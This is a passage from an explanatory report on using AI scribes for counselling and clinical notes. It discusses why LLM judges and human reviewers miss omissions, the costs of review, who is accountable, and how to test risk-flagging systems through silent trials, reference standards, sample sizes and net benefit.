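The gate also has to decide what counts as support. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that clinicians interpret as well as transcribe, so a check that requires a literal match will penalise valid inferences. Fox and colleagues describe a vendor's study in which the share of notes flagged changed by a factor of nearly four when reasonable clinical inferences counted as supported. The literal standard is probably better for counselling records, even though it raises more alarms. Software may classify "mood lability" as a reasonable inference from "I was up and down all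 week", but the overdiagnosis check is meant to prevent that kind of inference.

Notes can also legitimately include information that isn't in the transcript. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) separates clinicians' statements that the transcript supports from those based on observation, measurement, the chart or clinical judgement. For example, a counsellor might correctly add that her client looked exhausted, and a check against the transcript could flag this as unsupported. A service could avoid such false alarms by checking the model's draft before the counsellor edits it, but the check would then miss any mistakes she introduced.

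### A second model as checker

A simpler method is to give a second language model, called an LLM judge, the transcript and the draft and ask whether anything is wrong. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes one that rated the quality of health record summaries. Its ratings closely matched clinicians' (0.818 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and it took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for physicians. But a judge can rate quality well on average and still fail to detect that a particular sentence is missing.

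Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their audit of scribes. They took medical notes they had checked for completeness and made a flawed copy of each by removing, adding or altering a fact. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed copy a lower score than the original. Guessing would give a rate of 0.50. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the copy had added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it had an omission.

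The likely reason is that an invented statement gives the judge something to look up, while an omission leaves nothing in the note to check. Even when told to look for missing information and answer yes or no, the judges flagged about 40% of notes with omissions, but also 32% of complete notes. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) similarly found that judges of medical chatbots separated complete from incomplete answers at or slightly above chance.

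Omissions became easier to find when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues tried this with a multi-step pipeline, which flagged a note if a fact it had graded as critical was missing, and with a single long prompt that told the model to list the facts and check for them. The table compares both methods with the best of the ordinary judges, on the test notes and on 261 real notes from commercial scribes.

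| Method | Test notes with an omission flagged | Complete test notes flagged | Real notes with an omission flagged | Real notes with no confirmed error flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt that lists facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both new methods beat the ordinary judge on the test notes but still missed most of the omissions. They flagged far more real notes, with or without a known omission, because real notes leave out more. Some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that the earlier audit did not confirm. After the researchers adjusted the single prompt's threshold for real notes, it caught 32.2% of those with an omission and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the others. A service would need to adjust the threshold on its own notes, since one set on a developer's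 test notes is unlikely to suit them.

Suppose a service produces 1,000 drafts and 154 of them have an omission, the rate in the scribe audit. At the test-set rates, the pipeline would flag 38 of those 154 drafts and 23 of the complete ones. Most of its flags would be correct, which is much better than a gate that flags nine drafts in ten, but it would miss the other 116 drafts with omissions. The pipeline cost $0.45 a note and the single prompt less than $0.05, so a therapist who writes 100 notes a month would pay about $45 for the pipeline or less than $5 for the single prompt. The pipeline's flags are more useful because they identify the missing fact, while the single prompt returns only a score.

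These were medical consultations, where a missing allergy is clearly an omission. Omissions in counselling are probably harder to detect. In the earlier example of the sister and the papers, the software could find both remarks in the draft and report nothing missing, although the remarks suggest danger only when read together. The lead author also works at Composo, which uses one of the tested judges in its own evaluation work, though the results for that judge were poor.

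### Errors that both models share

A second model can catch the first model's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. If the speech recognition software transcribes "I'm safe at home" when the client said she was not, the draft will match the transcript, and any checker that works from the transcript will approve the mistake.

Using a checker from a different company does not necessarily help either. Fox and colleagues ran most of their tests with a GPT model and repeated two designs with a Gemini model. The Gemini model detected omissions somewhat better in one design, but like the GPT model, it was weaker on omissions (0.55 to 0.68) than on added or altered content (at least 0.95). In the scribe audit, adding a second company's model to the stricter reviewer, with a third model to break ties, changed the share of notes with a confirmed error by only one percentage point.

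The form of the question can matter more than the choice of model. When Lyu and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.3 to judge whether chatbot replies broke the clinicians' rules, it wrongly flagged a missing crisis resource in 55 of the 65 replies that contained one. When they asked the same model only whether the reply contained a recognised crisis resource, it answered yes for 54 of those 55. Narrow factual questions did not improve the whole system on every measure, though. The rule-based system raised false crisis alarms in 48.1% of the exchanges that the clinicians considered free of any crisis violation, compared with 28.4% for the judge.

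Several models can also vote. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* concludes that a jury of models can reliably reproduce experts' judgements when checking facts in clinical summaries. Its score measures whether facts are present, which fits the finding that models do better when they have something specific to look for. Voting can remove random mistakes, but not mistakes that every model makes.

### Linking the draft to the session

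Yang and Ha suggest that developers link summaries to their source, so that a reviewer can click on a sentence and see the passage it is based on. This would make unsupported content, such as a quarrel that never happened, quicker to find, because the reviewer would not have to search an hour of conversation for it. The links would not reveal omissions, because omitted material has no sentence in the draft to click on. To help reviewers find omissions, the software has to mark passages of the transcript that the draft leaves out.

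In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a system that flags sentences in both a summary and its source. Red flags mark statements in the summary that the source may not support, and blue flags mark source sentences that seem important and seem to be missing from the summary. A model rates each source sentence five times for importance and for whether the summary covers it, and the software averages the ratings. A sentence gets a blue flag only if both averages pass a threshold.

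The software sets the thresholds using documents in which the errors are already labelled. A service first chooses the miss rate it will accept, such as an average of 15% of the omissions in each document. The software starts with thresholds that flag nearly everything, then tests ones that flag less, stopping when the labelled documents no longer show with 95% confidence that the average miss rate is within 15%. Among the settings that pass, it uses the one that gives reviewers the least to read. Even a setting that missed nothing would need at least 19 labelled documents to pass, because a system with a true average miss rate of 15% could miss nothing in n documents by luck with a probability of up to 0.85ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 19.

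On transcripts of medical visits, CARE flagged 87.5% of unsupported sentences and 88.7% of omissions while marking about 14% of the summary and 29% of the transcript. GPT-5 supplied the labels and the smaller GPT-5-mini did the checking, so these figures would not reveal any errors the two models share. Two clinicians labelled 46 documents as a check, and CARE's red flags covered 88% of the unsupported sentences they identified. The clinicians did not fully agree on what counted as an omission, which limits how well any software could score.

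Counselling sessions would probably need many more flags than the medical visits, which averaged only 52 sentences and had summaries more than half as long as the transcripts. Hospital discharge records were closer in length to a fifty-minute session, at about 360 sentences, and their summaries were a tenth as long as the records. CARE marked 236 sentences per discharge record, or 66% of the source. With that many blue flags, a counsellor might save little time compared with reading the whole transcript.

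The limit on missed omissions is also only an average, so it may not hold for a particular kind of content. Remarks about suicide make up a tiny share of what clients say, so the software could meet its 15% target and still miss most of them. A counselling service could calibrate a separate check on sessions that involve risk, but it would first have to find enough of those sessions.

Bedi and colleagues also tried the flags with clinicians, in a preliminary study of 75 reviews. Clinicians themselves found 50.4% of the omissions without the flags and 60.3% with them. Coverage rose further, to 79.0%, apparently because that figure also includes omissions that the software flagged but the clinicians still missed. Reviews took no longer with the flags.

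## What human reviewers catch and miss

A counsellor who reviews a draft compares it with the session, then approves, edits or rejects it, or decides to assess the client further first. Under Yang and Ha's workflow, she also writes down the reason for her decision if the session contained high-risk content. She then signs the note, and it enters the record.

Clinicians who use scribes in ordinary practice spend much of this review fixing the scribe's output. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, studied a 2025 pilot in general practices and hospital clinics in the English Midlands, interviewing 45 people and observing for 16 hours. After each consultation, clinicians read and corrected the output, adding medication doses and bits of patient history that the scribe had missed and cutting unnecessary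 details. Those with a stand-alone scribe then pasted the text into the patient's record by hand. Secretaries also made some of these corrections, presumably without having heard the consultation.

### Why omissions are easy to miss

The counsellor can compare the draft with the transcript, if the service has kept it, or with what she remembers. Memory is quicker, but people tend to forget the exact words of a conversation well before they forget its gist. A counsellor who opens her drafts at the end of the day has talked to several other clients since the first. She will remember that the first client slept badly and had quarrelled with her brother, but she may no longer be sure whether the client said she would rather not wake up "some mornings" or "most mornings".

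A false statement is easier to catch from memory than an omission. If the draft says that the client quarrelled with her sister, the counsellor only has to recognise that this is wrong. If it leaves out the client's remark about not waking up, the counsellor has to recall the remark without a prompt. A fluent draft also reads like a complete account, so the counsellor may not think to look for anything missing.

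A counsellor who writes her own note has to go back over the session. A hospital clinician told Cresswell and colleagues that dictating a letter means "thinking about the facts, reading the facts, remembering the case". With an AI scribe, the model selects what goes in, and the clinician can approve the selection without thinking through the case herself. A few users also found that rereading AI summaries, unlike rereading their own notes, did not help them remember the consultation. These are impressions from a short pilot, but they matter for a counsellor who reviews her drafts days late.

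In the preliminary study of CARE, the system described earlier that flags errors in a summary and its source, clinicians who had the source but not the flags found only about half of the omissions.

### Doctors and radiologists

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a counsellor to sign a note that contains an invented symptom, or to skip a question about suicide because no flag appeared. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, heavy workloads, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system all make the bias more likely. Services can reduce it, but no method reliably removes it.

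PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch a language model's mistakes. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers checked whether the doctors' edits had removed the errors before the replies were ready to send.

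On average, the doctors missed 66.6% of the four faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected them all. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each faulty draft, so the result does not come from one unusually difficult error. In a survey, 90% of the doctors still called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. This is understandable, because a doctor who doesn't notice an error has no reason to trust the next draft less.

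The experiment was small, and doctors may read less carefully when no real patient will receive the reply. But nearly a quarter of the drafts were faulty, and if errors are rarer in practice, doctors may become less watchful and catch an even smaller share. All the doctors worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many mistakes they would have made in their own replies. A counsellor has an advantage over these doctors because she took part in the conversation the draft describes, which should help her most to notice invented statements.

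Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

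| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI product did not exist and the researchers chose its error rate. But counsellors will come to trust a good AI scribe in much the same way, after reading weeks of sound notes before the first dangerous one. Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the misleading cases right, so a service should not exempt senior counsellors from its checks.

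Similar experiments with counsellors and session notes are lacking. Prose may be harder to resist than a numerical rating, because fluent, assured language can suggest more confidence than the output deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### Social workers and their drafts

Social work offers closer evidence, because its records also describe distress, family conflict and danger in ordinary language. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Scribe and prejudice?*, a study of AI transcription tools, in February 2026. CASCAIDr (2026), a social care organisation, says the fieldwork covered 17 councils in England and Scotland and ran from spring to autumn 2025. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, presented the findings in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in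 social care?*. Most of the 39 interviews were with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were with people such as the managers who bought or evaluated them.

The social workers had no shared idea of what checking a draft meant. Some skimmed it for two minutes, looking for glaring errors, and pasted it into the council's system. Others went through it line by line and saved no time. Parker (2026) says that some spent hours checking, in *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article named after the institute's report.

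One social worker found that a draft described symptoms of suicidal ideation that nobody had discussed in the conversation, and removed the passage before it reached the council's system. Other drafts contained the wrong people's names, or dwelt on the weather and somebody's pets rather than the intense, distressing arguments between a child's parents. One social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

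The suicidal ideation case is good evidence that review can work. But an invented disclosure is also the sort of error a reviewer is most likely to catch, since a social worker would be startled to read that a client had discussed suicide when they hadn't. If the client had mentioned suicide and the draft had left it out, the social worker might have missed the omission in the same two-minute read.

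None of the interviewees said errors were getting through in their own work, but some had seen possible AI errors in their colleagues' records. Somebody had checked those records too, so the interviewees can't all be right about their own work. The doctors in the simulation were similarly confident. The interviews don't show how often errors got through, and Bruff says this is hard to know because councils mostly evaluate the tools by how much time they save.

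It was much clearer who was responsible than how the checking should be done. Rowley's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes one of the report's key insights, which begins "Social workers assume full responsibility for AI transcription tools". Bruff found the same principle in all his interviews with the industry, and social workers accepted it as part of their professional ethics. He also found very little guidance on how they should meet this responsibility.

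Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish council, has gone further than many. Its service director, Stephen Morgan, told the same webinar that staff must edit every note and take responsibility for it before copying it into the record. Line managers also check the records, partly to make sure that they are personal to the child or family and do not read as if AI had written them. Both rules are sensible, but neither guarantees accuracy. A social worker can edit a note without checking it against anything, and a manager who wasn't at the meeting may approve a well-written, personal account that leaves out the main event.

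### The cost of checking

Suppose a counsellor holds 25 sessions a week and each draft saves her 8 minutes of writing. (All figures here are assumptions.) If she spends 5 minutes checking each draft, she gains 3 minutes a session, or 75 minutes a week. If she spends 20 minutes comparing each draft with the transcript, she loses 12 minutes a session, or 300 minutes a week.

Reading the transcript of a 5,000-word session at 250 words a minute takes a reviewer twenty minutes, before any corrections. Listening to the recording at normal speed would take fifty minutes.

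She could read the whole transcript for only some sessions. Each full check takes 15 minutes longer than a quick one, so if she does *k* full checks a week, she saves 75 − 15*k* minutes. With two full checks she saves 45 minutes, and with five she saves nothing. Choosing the right sessions is difficult because she will naturally pick the ones that worried her, and a remark she has forgotten won't prompt her to check the transcript.

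If the counsellor spent two minutes on each check, like the quickest social workers, she would save 150 minutes. A service that measures only time saved will therefore rate the counsellor who spends the least time checking as its most successful.

These sums don't include the time people spend reading the note later. A GP told Cresswell and colleagues that reading the scribe's account of a previous consultation took five minutes, compared with 20 seconds for the GP's own brief notes. If a counsellor lost that much time before each of her 25 sessions, she would lose almost two hours a week, more than the 75 minutes she saved. The loss would probably be smaller in counselling, where many practitioners already write longer notes than GPs do.

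Studies of AI-drafted messages to patients also suggest that reviewing drafts can use up the time they save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply, based on an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. At a New York health system, 75 staff used only 19.4% of the drafts they received, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. A counselling service could avoid some of this waste by letting counsellors request a draft when they want one, since checking a two-page draft doesn't help a therapist who would have written two lines about an uneventful session.

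### Whether a signature is enough

Critics sometimes underestimate the case for relying on the professional's signature. The counsellor heard the session, knows the client and is already responsible for everything else in the record. If responsibility were spread among the service, the software company and the model's developer, each might assume that another had checked. Parker criticises the current arrangements but accepts that tools used responsibly may produce notes at least as good as those of an overstretched social worker.

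Morgan calls the tool "a Dictaphone and a typist", and the company behind Berries similarly compares a scribe to an assistant who types a clinician's notes. The comparison works for errors such as a misspelt name, but not for omissions. Nobody thought it unfair to hold a social worker responsible for a typed letter, but she had already decided what it should contain when she dictated it, so she knew what to look for when it came back. With a scribe, the software selects what to include, and she has to work out what is missing.

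Critics object that the signature shifts blame onto someone who cannot check properly. Parker argues that frontline staff may be taking on risks they can't assess or tackle, because the risks come from the underlying models. Her example is slight but persistent gender bias, which counsellors cannot detect from their own drafts. Bruff asks whether social workers should answer for decisions that Silicon Valley companies made. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that social workers could face professional or legal repercussions for mistakes in AI-written case notes.

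Detailed guidance on AI would help, but participants at an event held by Social Work England, the profession's regulator, debated whether prescriptive guidance might conflict with holding social workers accountable for their own practice. If a regulator decided that five minutes of checking was enough, a social worker who had spent five minutes could reasonably say that she had done her job.

The critics have the better argument when the counsellor lacks the means to check the note. It is reasonable to hold her responsible for a quarrel the scribe invented if she had the transcript and enough time to read it, but much less so if the service deleted the transcript, filled the time she saved with more clients and never told her that the scribe tends to leave out family history. A service that relies on signatures should therefore be able to say what material each counsellor had when she signed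 and how long she had to read it.

### Influence before the signature

Hider, Wright and Needle (2026), in *Clinical Reach into the Cognitive Space (CRITiCS)*, argue that clinicians need a say in how a model works long before they judge its output. They call this "reach" and write mainly about AI that helps with case formulation, which is a working explanation of a person's difficulties. Their argument starts from the weak signals that investigators often find after a suicide or homicide, when a single sentence in the notes turns out to have pointed to the danger. The clinician remains accountable for missing that sentence even if the software missed it too, so Hider and colleagues want clinicians to have a say in how a system defines and detects signals and how people respond to them.

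A counsellor who only signs notes can influence the response to a risk, but has very little influence over how risk is defined or detected. For example, a client might mention that her sister would be good with the children. If counsellors had a say in the definition, they could tell the developer that plans for somebody else to look after the children can be a sign of danger. A say in detection would let the client's own counsellor see which sentences the software had picked out, search the transcript herself and ask why the software had raised no flag. The Korean classifiers described earlier allow neither, because they return a 1 or a 0 with a cutoff fixed in the code.

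Clinicians also need this influence to prevent false alarms. Hider and colleagues warn that people without clinical experience can overemphasise weak signals, for example by mistaking grief for a severe depressive episode, and that the resulting treatment and stigma can cause harm. A counsellor who knows that her client's mother died last month can correct that mistake, but if she can change only the final wording, she will have to correct it again after every session.

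The framework is a proposal without data, and it leaves open how much reach is enough and how to measure it. Hider and colleagues say that people need to supervise clinical thinking more closely as they control less of it. That may well be true, but the experiments make it doubtful that people will do so, since the radiologists deferred to a system after it had been right only ten times. They also recommend that systems report how confident they are, so that clinicians do not trust them too much. That would help only if the reported confidence were lower when the system was wrong, and a model that has left a remark about suicide out of a summary may still report high confidence in it.

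### Ways to improve review

Linking each sentence in a draft to the matching transcript passage should help reviewers find false statements faster. The closest evidence is the preliminary CARE study, in which flags helped clinicians find somewhat more omissions without slowing them down. That improvement depended on marking what the summary had left out, which ordinary links do not do, so a service should ask vendors for both links and omission flags.

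Active confirmation requires the counsellor to do something specific before she can sign. The Vanderbilt trial of suicide-risk alerts gives some support for interrupting people, since pop-ups led to far more documented assessments than small notices did. But clinicians documented only about half of the assessments they had clicked to accept, so a box that says "I have checked this note" would probably be no more reliable.

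For a more useful confirmation, the counsellor would write a line or two about the session before the draft opens, including anything the client said about danger. She would be recalling the session while it was fresh, and could then compare the draft with what she wrote. Fox and colleagues helped software find omissions in a similar way, by having it list the facts in a transcript before looking for them in the note. The method still needs testing with people, but it would take perhaps a minute a session.

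A service could measure how much its reviewers miss by planting errors in drafts. The software would occasionally add a false statement to a draft or remove an important one, then record whether the counsellor noticed. It would have to restore the text before the note could enter the record, and staff would need to know about the tests. The case for testing is strong because neither the doctors in the simulation nor the social workers in the interviews seemed to realise how much reviewers can miss. It is not known whether the tests would make reviewers more careful.

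The results would be more precise for a service than for any one counsellor. If one draft in 50 contained a planted error, a counsellor with 25 sessions a week would see about 25 such errors a year. If she caught a third of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. Ten counsellors together would see about 250, narrowing the range to 28% to 39%. That is precise enough to decide whether review needs to change, but one counsellor's figures would be a poor basis for disciplining her.

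Time pressure makes automation bias more likely, which is the main reason to expect protected checking time to help. Parker wants services to reserve some of the saved time for review instead of using it all for other work. Morgan says Dumfries and Galloway did not introduce its tool to cut costs, but he knows of other areas that saw the freed time as a chance to give social workers more cases. If a service added one client for every hour saved, it would use up the time that the original calculation had set aside for checking.

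A second reviewer is expensive, so is best reserved for high-risk cases. If two reviewers each caught a third of the errors independently, together they would catch 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a plausible error can fool both, and the second may check less carefully after seeing that the first approved the note. A supervisor should therefore read the transcript before seeing the counsellor's edits.

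The service also has to decide which cases count as high-risk. If it sends only flagged sessions for a second review, nobody rechecks the sessions in which both the software and the counsellor missed the danger. Adding a small random sample of unflagged sessions would find a few of these. Reviewing two flagged sessions and one random one, at 20 minutes a transcript, would take a supervisor an hour a week for each counsellor, which is most of the 75 minutes the counsellor had saved.

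## Testing a system before it informs care

Before Talkspace gave its note-writing tool to any therapists, its developers tried a prototype on one invented conversation. Pilot therapists started using the tool in April 2024, according to *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers*, and by June the company had opened it to its whole network for individual therapy. The developers adjusted their prompts until the notes that therapists submitted matched the drafts by more than 90% on average.

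That measure counts shared text, so drafts that therapists leave alone score higher, whether or not they are accurate. A therapist who didn't read the draft would raise the score. The software required at least one edit before a therapist could submit a note, but changing a single word would apparently be enough.

A service can learn more, at less risk to its clients, by testing a system in four stages.

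| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The system processes past sessions | Obvious errors, and which version makes fewest | How it copes with live audio, or how staff respond |
| Simulated sessions | Actors or staff follow a script | Whether particular remarks reach the draft or raise a flag | How often real clients make such remarks, and in what words |
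| Silent running | The system processes live sessions, but counsellors don't see the output | Error rates and the number of flags in ordinary use | Whether staff catch errors or act on flags |
| Supervised pilot | A few trained counsellors use the output and review every draft | How review works, how long it takes and what follows a flag | Whether clients do better, without a large enough comparison group |

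### From old sessions to a pilot

A retrospective test needs recordings or transcripts, because reviewers can't tell from an old note alone what its author left out. A service that deletes transcripts once the counsellor has signed the note will have to ask some clients for permission to keep theirs for testing.

The service should also test the system on different sessions from those it used to adjust it. Saha and Edgcomb generated 300 synthetic notes for each task, used 100 to refine the prompt and left those out of the results. Otherwise the score would partly reflect how well the prompt fitted those particular notes. They also recommend deciding in advance how to count missing or unreadable answers. For risk flags, a missing answer should count as no flag, since that is what the counsellor would see.

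Simulated sessions follow a script, so the right answer is known in advance. An actor can mutter halfway through that she would rather not wake up, and the service can check whether the draft includes the remark. It can then repeat the script with a different accent or a bad phone line. But scripted clients tend to speak more clearly than real ones. Bokhari and colleagues call their simulation in Dubai exploratory and ask for evaluation with real patients.

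Silent running, also called a silent trial, can provide local evidence of a system's performance, equity and safety. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) describe the lack of such evidence as a major gap, but many silent trials provide little of it. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles and found 75 that qualified. Most reported technical measures, and far fewer checked the output against what was clinically true of the patients. There are no formal guidelines for such trials, although Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) says an international project, CANAIRI, is preparing some.

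During a silent test, counsellors don't see the system's flags. If the system flags a client who has described a suicide plan, and her counsellor has missed it, somebody ought to step in. The service could have a clinician outside the treating team read the flags each day and intervene only when the transcript suggests immediate danger. The test would no longer be completely silent, but intervening wouldn't change its detection figures, because the software would already have recorded its answer. Clients still have to consent to the recording.

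A supervised pilot is the first stage where anyone can observe staff using the system with real clients. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which sets out a similar sequence for heart medicine, recommends examining usability, automation bias, how often clinicians override the system and unintended effects on their work. A pilot also exposes routine but important failures. The rate at which Talkspace's tool failed to produce a draft was usually below 0.2%, but it reached 17% during one week of technical outages. Counsellors need to be able to write a note without the software.

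### Who decides what the right answer was

Someone has to decide that a risk was present before anyone can say that a system missed it. This judgement is the reference standard, and for risk flags it usually comes from a panel of clinicians.

In the krisenchat study described earlier, Thomas and colleagues had four psychologists practise together on other cases and then rate each chat history independently. A risk factor counted as present only if at least three of them saw it, so a model that found a suicide plan would be marked wrong if only two psychologists had seen one. In their chatbot test, Areias and colleagues counted a conversation as risky if any one psychologist flagged it. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* used the most common of three clinicians' ratings, or the middle one if all three differed. The same system could get quite different scores under these rules.

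Thomas and colleagues measured agreement among the psychologists with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| What the psychologists rated | Agreement (α) |
|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.91 |
| Moderate risk | 0.67 |
| High risk | 0.63 |
| Very high risk | 0.76 |
| Hearing voices | 1.00 |
| Hopelessness | 0.62 |

The psychologists worked in the same suicide prevention unit and met between rating sessions to discuss their approach, so clinicians from different services would probably agree less. Hopelessness is a particular problem because the scale they used counts it triple. People disagree about simpler matters too. In *Preprocessing Large-Scale Conversational Datasets*, two raters decided whether each of 51 transcripts recorded a therapy session and, if so, what type. They agreed on 44 (86.3%).

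A few mistakes by the panel can badly distort a sensitivity figure. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions truly involve risk and a system flags exactly those 20. The panel recognises 16 of them and wrongly labels 10 other sessions as risky. The panel has judged 986 sessions correctly, but the system flagged only 16 of the 26 sessions the panel labelled risky, so its measured sensitivity is 62% instead of 100%.

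When the clinicians on a panel disagree, a system can also look more accurate than it is, if it overlooks the same indirect remarks as the panel. A service should therefore publish how often the clinicians agree with each other next to the system's accuracy. Once a system agrees with the clinicians as often as they agree with each other, comparing it with the panel can't show whether a newer version is better.

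To check a draft for omissions, two clinicians could read the transcript before they see the draft and list what a colleague taking over the case would need to know. They also need a written rule for borderline content, such as listing any remark about not wanting to live even if the client denies having a plan.

Staff decisions are a flawed reference standard, although they are already in the record. *The silent trial*, a study of software that reads kidney ultrasounds, counted a patient as having an obstruction if surgeons operated, and lists this as a limitation because surgery also depends on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's preferences. The problem would be worse in a counselling service that counted crisis referrals as the true risk cases, because every session in which the counsellor missed the danger would count as safe, and a system that flagged the danger would be marked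 wrong.

### How many sessions a test needs

A system that flags all 60 risk cases in a test could plausibly still miss one at-risk client in 20. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of a perfect score on *n* cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so the upper 95% bound on the miss rate for 60 cases is about 3 ÷ 60, or 5%.

If 2% of sessions involve risk, finding 60 cases takes about 3,000 sessions. A service that holds 1,000 sessions a month would need three months, and a solo counsellor who holds 25 a week would need more than two years. Someone would also have to read all 3,000 transcripts to identify the sessions that involved risk, which would take 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each. Even then, a system that caught 54 of the 60 cases would have a measured sensitivity of 90%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 95%.

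These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but clients at risk tend to come back. The very-high-risk users in the krisenchat sample had a median of 33 counselling sessions, compared with 7 for low-risk users. Suppose 60 risky sessions came from 15 clients and, depending on how each client talked, the system either detected the risk in all of that client's sessions or missed it in all of them. The test would then provide only as much evidence as 15 independent cases, and a perfect score would be consistent with a miss rate as high as about 18%.

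The Gold Coast hospital trial shows how little a small test can establish. Memon and colleagues scored 18 AI notes from a silent run in five clinics. The notes averaged 4.83 out of 5 for freedom from hallucinations and a perfect 5 for freedom from bias. After the live trial that followed, which covered 7,499 consultations, nearly half of the staff who answered the survey reported hallucinations and 16% reported bias. The two results are compatible, because bias could be absent from 18 notes and still affect up to about 15% of all notes.

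### Adding risk cases to the sample

Researchers often avoid reading thousands of ordinary sessions by enriching the sample, which means including a higher share of risk cases than occurs naturally. Thomas and colleagues did this when they picked their 100 users from 439 rated cases. Enrichment makes positive predictive value look far too good, as the earlier example of flags at different rates of risk showed. Sensitivity and specificity depend less directly on the share of risk cases, but the choice of cases can distort them too.

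The groups chosen for a test may differ in ways unrelated to what people said about risk. In the krisenchat sample, very-high-risk users had written a median of 370 messages, compared with 74 for low-risk users. A program that measured only the length of each history could have told many of these users apart, but it would be useless on single sessions that all last fifty minutes.

How a service finds its extra risk cases matters even more. The easiest method is to search the records for sessions in which counsellors noted a risk, but this leaves out the sessions in which they missed one, and catching those is the reason to have flags.

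A fairer method is to read every flagged session and a random sample of the rest. In the earlier example of 1,000 sessions, the system raised 116 flags, 18 of them correct. Reading those 116 transcripts and 200 of the 884 unflagged ones would take reviewers about 105 hours, rather than the 333 needed to read all 1,000. If they found no risk in the 200, the rate of risk among unflagged sessions could still be as high as 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%. That would mean about 13 missed cases and a sensitivity of 18 ÷ 31, or 58%. The method gives a good estimate of how many flags are correct, but it takes a much larger random sample to show that the system misses few cases.

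### Calibration and net benefit

A system that gives probabilities needs its calibration checked at the service that will use it. The service can group sessions into bands by predicted risk and compare the predictions in each band with what reviewers found. Suppose a developer calibrated a model on sessions of which 5% involved risk. If only 2% do at the new service and nothing else differs, a session that the model rates at 30% would have a risk of about 14%. Silent running is the best time to check calibration, because nobody is yet acting on the predictions in ways that could change the outcomes.

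Good calibration alone does not make a system useful. A model that gave every session a risk of 2% would be well calibrated at this service, but counsellors could not use it to distinguish higher-risk sessions from lower-risk ones.

Net benefit measures whether acting on the flags does more good than harm. It subtracts false alarms from correct flags, after weighting the false alarms by how much the service minds them:

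Net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and *n* the number of sessions. The service has to choose *p*, the risk at which a clinician would act. If she would phone a client at 5% risk, she accepts 19 unnecessary calls for each call to someone in danger, so each false alarm counts 1/19 as much as a correct flag. The table applies this to the same 1,000 sessions.

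| Whom the service phones | At-risk clients | Other clients | Net benefit at *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flagged clients | 18 | 98 | 0.013 |
| Everybody | 20 | 980 | −0.032 |

A net benefit of 0.013 is equivalent to finding 13 at-risk clients per 1,000 sessions with no false alarms. Although 98 of the 116 flags are wrong, following them up is better than phoning nobody and much better than treating every session as high risk. This holds for any *p* between about 0.2% and 15.5%. A *p* of 5% or less may be reasonable for a phone call, but sending the police to a client's home would need a much higher one. At 20%, acting on these flags would do more harm than good.

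However, comparing the flags with phoning nobody overstates their benefit. If the counsellors already knew about 15 of the 18 clients, as supposed earlier, the flags would add 3 correct calls and 98 unnecessary ones. Their net benefit at 5% would be 0.003 − 0.005, or about −0.002. They would be worth having only for a service willing to act on a risk below about 3%. Silent running can show how many of these clients counsellors already know about, if they write down their own assessment of each session while the flags stay hidden.

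The choice of *p* also affects where to set the cutoff for a flag. Saha and Edgcomb used the Youden index to choose the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. That cutoff is best for a clinician who would act at a risk equal to the average, 2% in this example. A clinician who would act only at a risk of 5% or higher needs a stricter cutoff.

### Results for different groups of clients

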